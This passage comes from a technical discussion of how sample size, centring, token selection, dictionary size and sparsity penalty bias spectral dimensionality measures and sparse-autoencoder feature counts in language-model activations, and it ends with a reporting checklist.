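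With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected PR was much too low in every layer, but its profile across the layers had roughly the right shape. The corrected PR rose towards the middle layers and then fell, with finer variation between layers that the uncorrected values had hidden. The formula predicts this, since a small sample shrinks the differences between layers without reversing them. The order can reverse when two studies use different sample sizes. For example, a layer with a true PR of 500 measured on 48 inputs would appear to have a lower PR than a layer with a true PR of 100 measured on 483 inputs.

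### Effective rank in small samples

The effective rank is also too low in small samples. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of a random sample, gives the size of the error for a layer of 512 independent, normally distributed neurons with equal variances. The correct value for every spectral count in the table is 512.

| Count | 512 inputs | 5,120 inputs |
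|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 256 | 465 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalue form | 311 | 487 |
| Effective rank, singular-value form | 412 | 505 |

Sampling makes equal eigenvalues look unequal, and the participation ratio is most sensitive to the largest ones. A researcher with 512 inputs could conclude that the spectrum has a few dominant directions, even though the gap between the counts comes entirely from sampling.

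Averaging over different inputs can estimate sums of powers of the eigenvalues without bias, because these sums are averages of products of activations. It does not remove the bias in the effective rank, which depends on entropy. Entropy contains a logarithm, which no finite sum of powers reproduces exactly. Anyone reporting an effective rank should therefore use many more inputs than neurons and check that the result barely changes when half of the inputs are left out.

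### Centring and standardising

Centring means subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs. Covariance includes this step by definition, but some software calculates singular values directly from the raw activations. The result then includes an extra direction, from the origin to the mean activation.

Suppose a layer has 100 independent neurons, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Their covariance matrix has 100 equal eigenvalues, so every spectral count is 100. If the activations are not centred, one eigenvalue is 101 and the other 99 are 1. The PR falls to 3.9, the eigenvalue form of the effective rank to 19, and the singular-value form to 88.

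The usual centring subtracts each neuron's average over the inputs. Subtracting each input's average over the neurons generally gives a different PR. Chun and colleagues call the first PR the task dimensionality, since it measures how activity varies with the input, and the second the neuron dimensionality. The two neurons with variance 5 and covariance 4 have a task dimensionality of 1.22. If their means are zero, subtracting their average for each input removes the direction in which they rise together, so their neuron dimensionality is exactly 1.

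Standardising centres each neuron's activation and then divides it by its standard deviation, so that a neuron with large activations no longer dominates. But the count then depends on the choice of axes, which removes one of the main advantages of spectral counts. Standardising the same two neurons leaves the PR at 1.22, because their variances are already equal. If we first rotate the axes to the principal directions, the variances are 9 and 1 and the covariance is zero. Standardising then makes both variances 1, and the PR is 2.

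The published evidence does not separate the effects of these choices from the effect of the formula. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues calculated RankMe from raw activations and the covariance effective rank from centred and standardised ones. They used each measure to choose a layer for classification and clustering, then measured how far its score fell below the best layer's. Over 21 combinations of model and task, the average shortfall was 1.43 percentage points for RankMe, 3.99 for the covariance effective rank and 2.49 for always choosing the last layer. RankMe also uses singular values where the covariance effective rank uses their squares, so the difference between the two measures could come from the formula, the preprocessing or both.

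### Which tokens to include

A language model produces one activation vector per token, and researchers reduce these to a sample in different ways. Chun and colleagues kept the last token of each sentence. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues averaged over each input's tokens, excluding padding and special tokens. Bereska and colleagues summed latent activations over every token.

Averaging activations over tokens before computing the PR can change it by a large factor. Suppose a token's activation has two parts. One part is the same for every token in a text and varies between texts along 10 directions. The other varies independently from token to token along 100 other directions. If all 110 variances are equal, the PR over single tokens is 110. Averaging 100 tokens from each text leaves the first part unchanged but divides the variance of the second by 100, so the PR drops to about 12.

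Excluding a few tokens can matter just as much when massive activations occur at fixed positions, such as the first token of each text in Llama-3.1-8B. Chun and colleagues probably avoided most of these activations because they used the last token of each sentence, which is seldom also the first. This may partly explain why they found the highest PR in the middle layers while Oskin found the lowest there, although the two studies also used different models and texts.

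Chun and colleagues also account for samples with the wrong composition. If 90% of the available texts are English but the question concerns an even mixture of languages, one can weight each text by its language's intended share divided by that language's share of the sample. The averages over different inputs then use these weights.

### Dictionary size and sparsity penalty

The feature count F depends on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as well as on the activations. Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. A larger dictionary might keep finding finer features, in which case F would have no natural value.

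Bereska and colleagues tested this on the parity task from their dropout experiments, which is simple enough to limit the number of meaningful features. The networks had 64 hidden neurons. For each of four sparsity penalties, they trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents, or half to 16 times the number of neurons.

With a penalty of 0.1 or 1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept rising over the whole range of dictionary sizes. The paper attributes this rise to feature splitting, since a larger dictionary can divide one feature among more latents. With a penalty of 10, the SAEs suppressed the features, so a level curve there would be weak evidence about the network.

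The penalty should produce this behaviour at both extremes. A latent whose direction has length 1 should switch on only if the other latents leave more than λ/2 unexplained along that direction, where λ is the penalty. For a penalty of 0.01 the threshold is 0.005, so a latent can switch on even if it improves the reconstruction only slightly. For a penalty of 10 the threshold is 5, which may exceed most of the activations in a small network.

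The threshold is a length in the units of the activations, so the effect of a penalty of 0.1 depends on their scale. Multiplying all the activations by ten has the same effect on training as dividing the penalty by ten. In this experiment, this change would move an SAE from the range where F levels off to the range where F keeps growing.

Bereska and colleagues advise comparing F under identical settings, but sharing a penalty of 0.1 does not make the settings identical for two networks with different activation scales. Dropout, adversarial training and extra width can all change the scale of a layer's activations, so some of the differences in F that they found in those experiments could come from the SAEs. Rescaling the activations to a common average length before training the SAEs would remove the difference in scale.

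A plateau shows that F has stopped depending on dictionary size, but F could still level off at the wrong number if the SAE consistently splits or merges certain features. The experiment also used very small networks. The Pythia-70M dictionaries were all the same size, so it is unclear whether F had levelled off there.

### How much data F needs

Bereska and colleagues report that F in Pythia-70M levels off after about 20,000 samples. They used the same number of texts, so the evidence that F would stay level with more is limited.

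F is likely to be too low in small samples, for much the same reason as the effective rank. F is a plug-in estimate, meaning that the calculation treats each latent's share of the observed activation as its true share. Chance makes the observed shares less even than the true ones on average, which lowers the entropy. For n independent draws from K latents, with n much larger than K, the entropy estimate is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n) on average.

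Suppose 1,000 latents are equally common and always fire with the same strength, so the true F is 1,000. The estimate is about 560 after 1,000 independent firings, 950 after 10,000 and 995 after 100,000. In a language model, firings on the same text are not independent, so the number of independent draws is between the number of texts and the number of firings. A layer with about 21,000 live latents would need far more than 20,000 independent draws, and several million would be plenty.

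The other effective numbers of the masses respond differently to sample size. The count of live latents keeps rising as more text activates rarer latents. The participation ratio of the masses is the least sensitive to rare latents, and the method of Chun and colleagues suggests a way to correct it. The ratio's denominator is the sum of squared shares, which one can estimate by multiplying each latent's activations on pairs of different texts, so that no text is compared with itself.

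The composition of the sample can matter more than its size. Schaeffer and colleagues provide an example with text labels instead of latents. They recorded what time was compared to in each of 750 model answers, and the exponentiated entropy of these comparisons was 6.23. In 132 of the answers, the model had offered several metaphors instead of one. Restricting the sample to the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor lowered the exponentiated entropy to 1.86. This removed fewer than a fifth of the answers, but 26 of the 37 kinds of comparison appeared only in answers with several metaphors.

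Bereska and colleagues saw a similar dependence in their adversarial experiments, where they calculated F on both ordinary and perturbed images. The gap between the two values was sometimes negligible and sometimes substantial, and they could not explain why it varied.

### Retraining the dictionary

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it again on the same activations gives a different dictionary. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that this could change F for the same network. In the parity experiments they trained three to five SAEs for each combination of settings, but for Pythia-70M they used one published SAE for each location in the network.

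F depends only on the list of activation masses, so two dictionaries with no latent in common can have the same F if their masses are equally uneven. Delisle and Tan's finding that many latents fail to reappear after retraining therefore doesn't imply that F is unstable. Measuring the spread of F requires computing it for several training runs. The spread could be large in layers with massive activations, where F depends on how many latents share the dominant direction.

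### A reporting checklist

Readers can compare two published counts only if both papers state the choices that move them. For every count, a paper should report:

- the model, the layer, its width, and whether the activations come from the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream;
- the dataset, the number of texts and the number of tokens;
- which tokens the sample includes, whether the researchers averaged over them, and which positions or outliers they excluded;
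- the same count from half of the texts, to show whether it has levelled off.

For a spectral count, the paper should add:

- the formula in full, including whether the shares come from singular values or eigenvalues;
- whether the researchers centred the neurons, standardised them or rescaled each activation vector;
- for a PR, the value corrected for the number of inputs next to the uncorrected one;
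- the list of eigenvalues, from which readers can calculate any other spectral count.

For F, it should add:

- the type of SAE, the number of latents, the sparsity penalty and the average length of the activation vectors in training;
- whether the masses take the lengths of the dictionary directions into account;
- F for at least two other dictionary sizes, trained in the same way;
- the mean and spread of F over several SAEs with different random seeds;
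- the number of live latents, with the firing rate that qualifies a latent as live, and the participation ratio of the masses;
- the share of variance that the SAE explains, both in total and outside the dominant direction.
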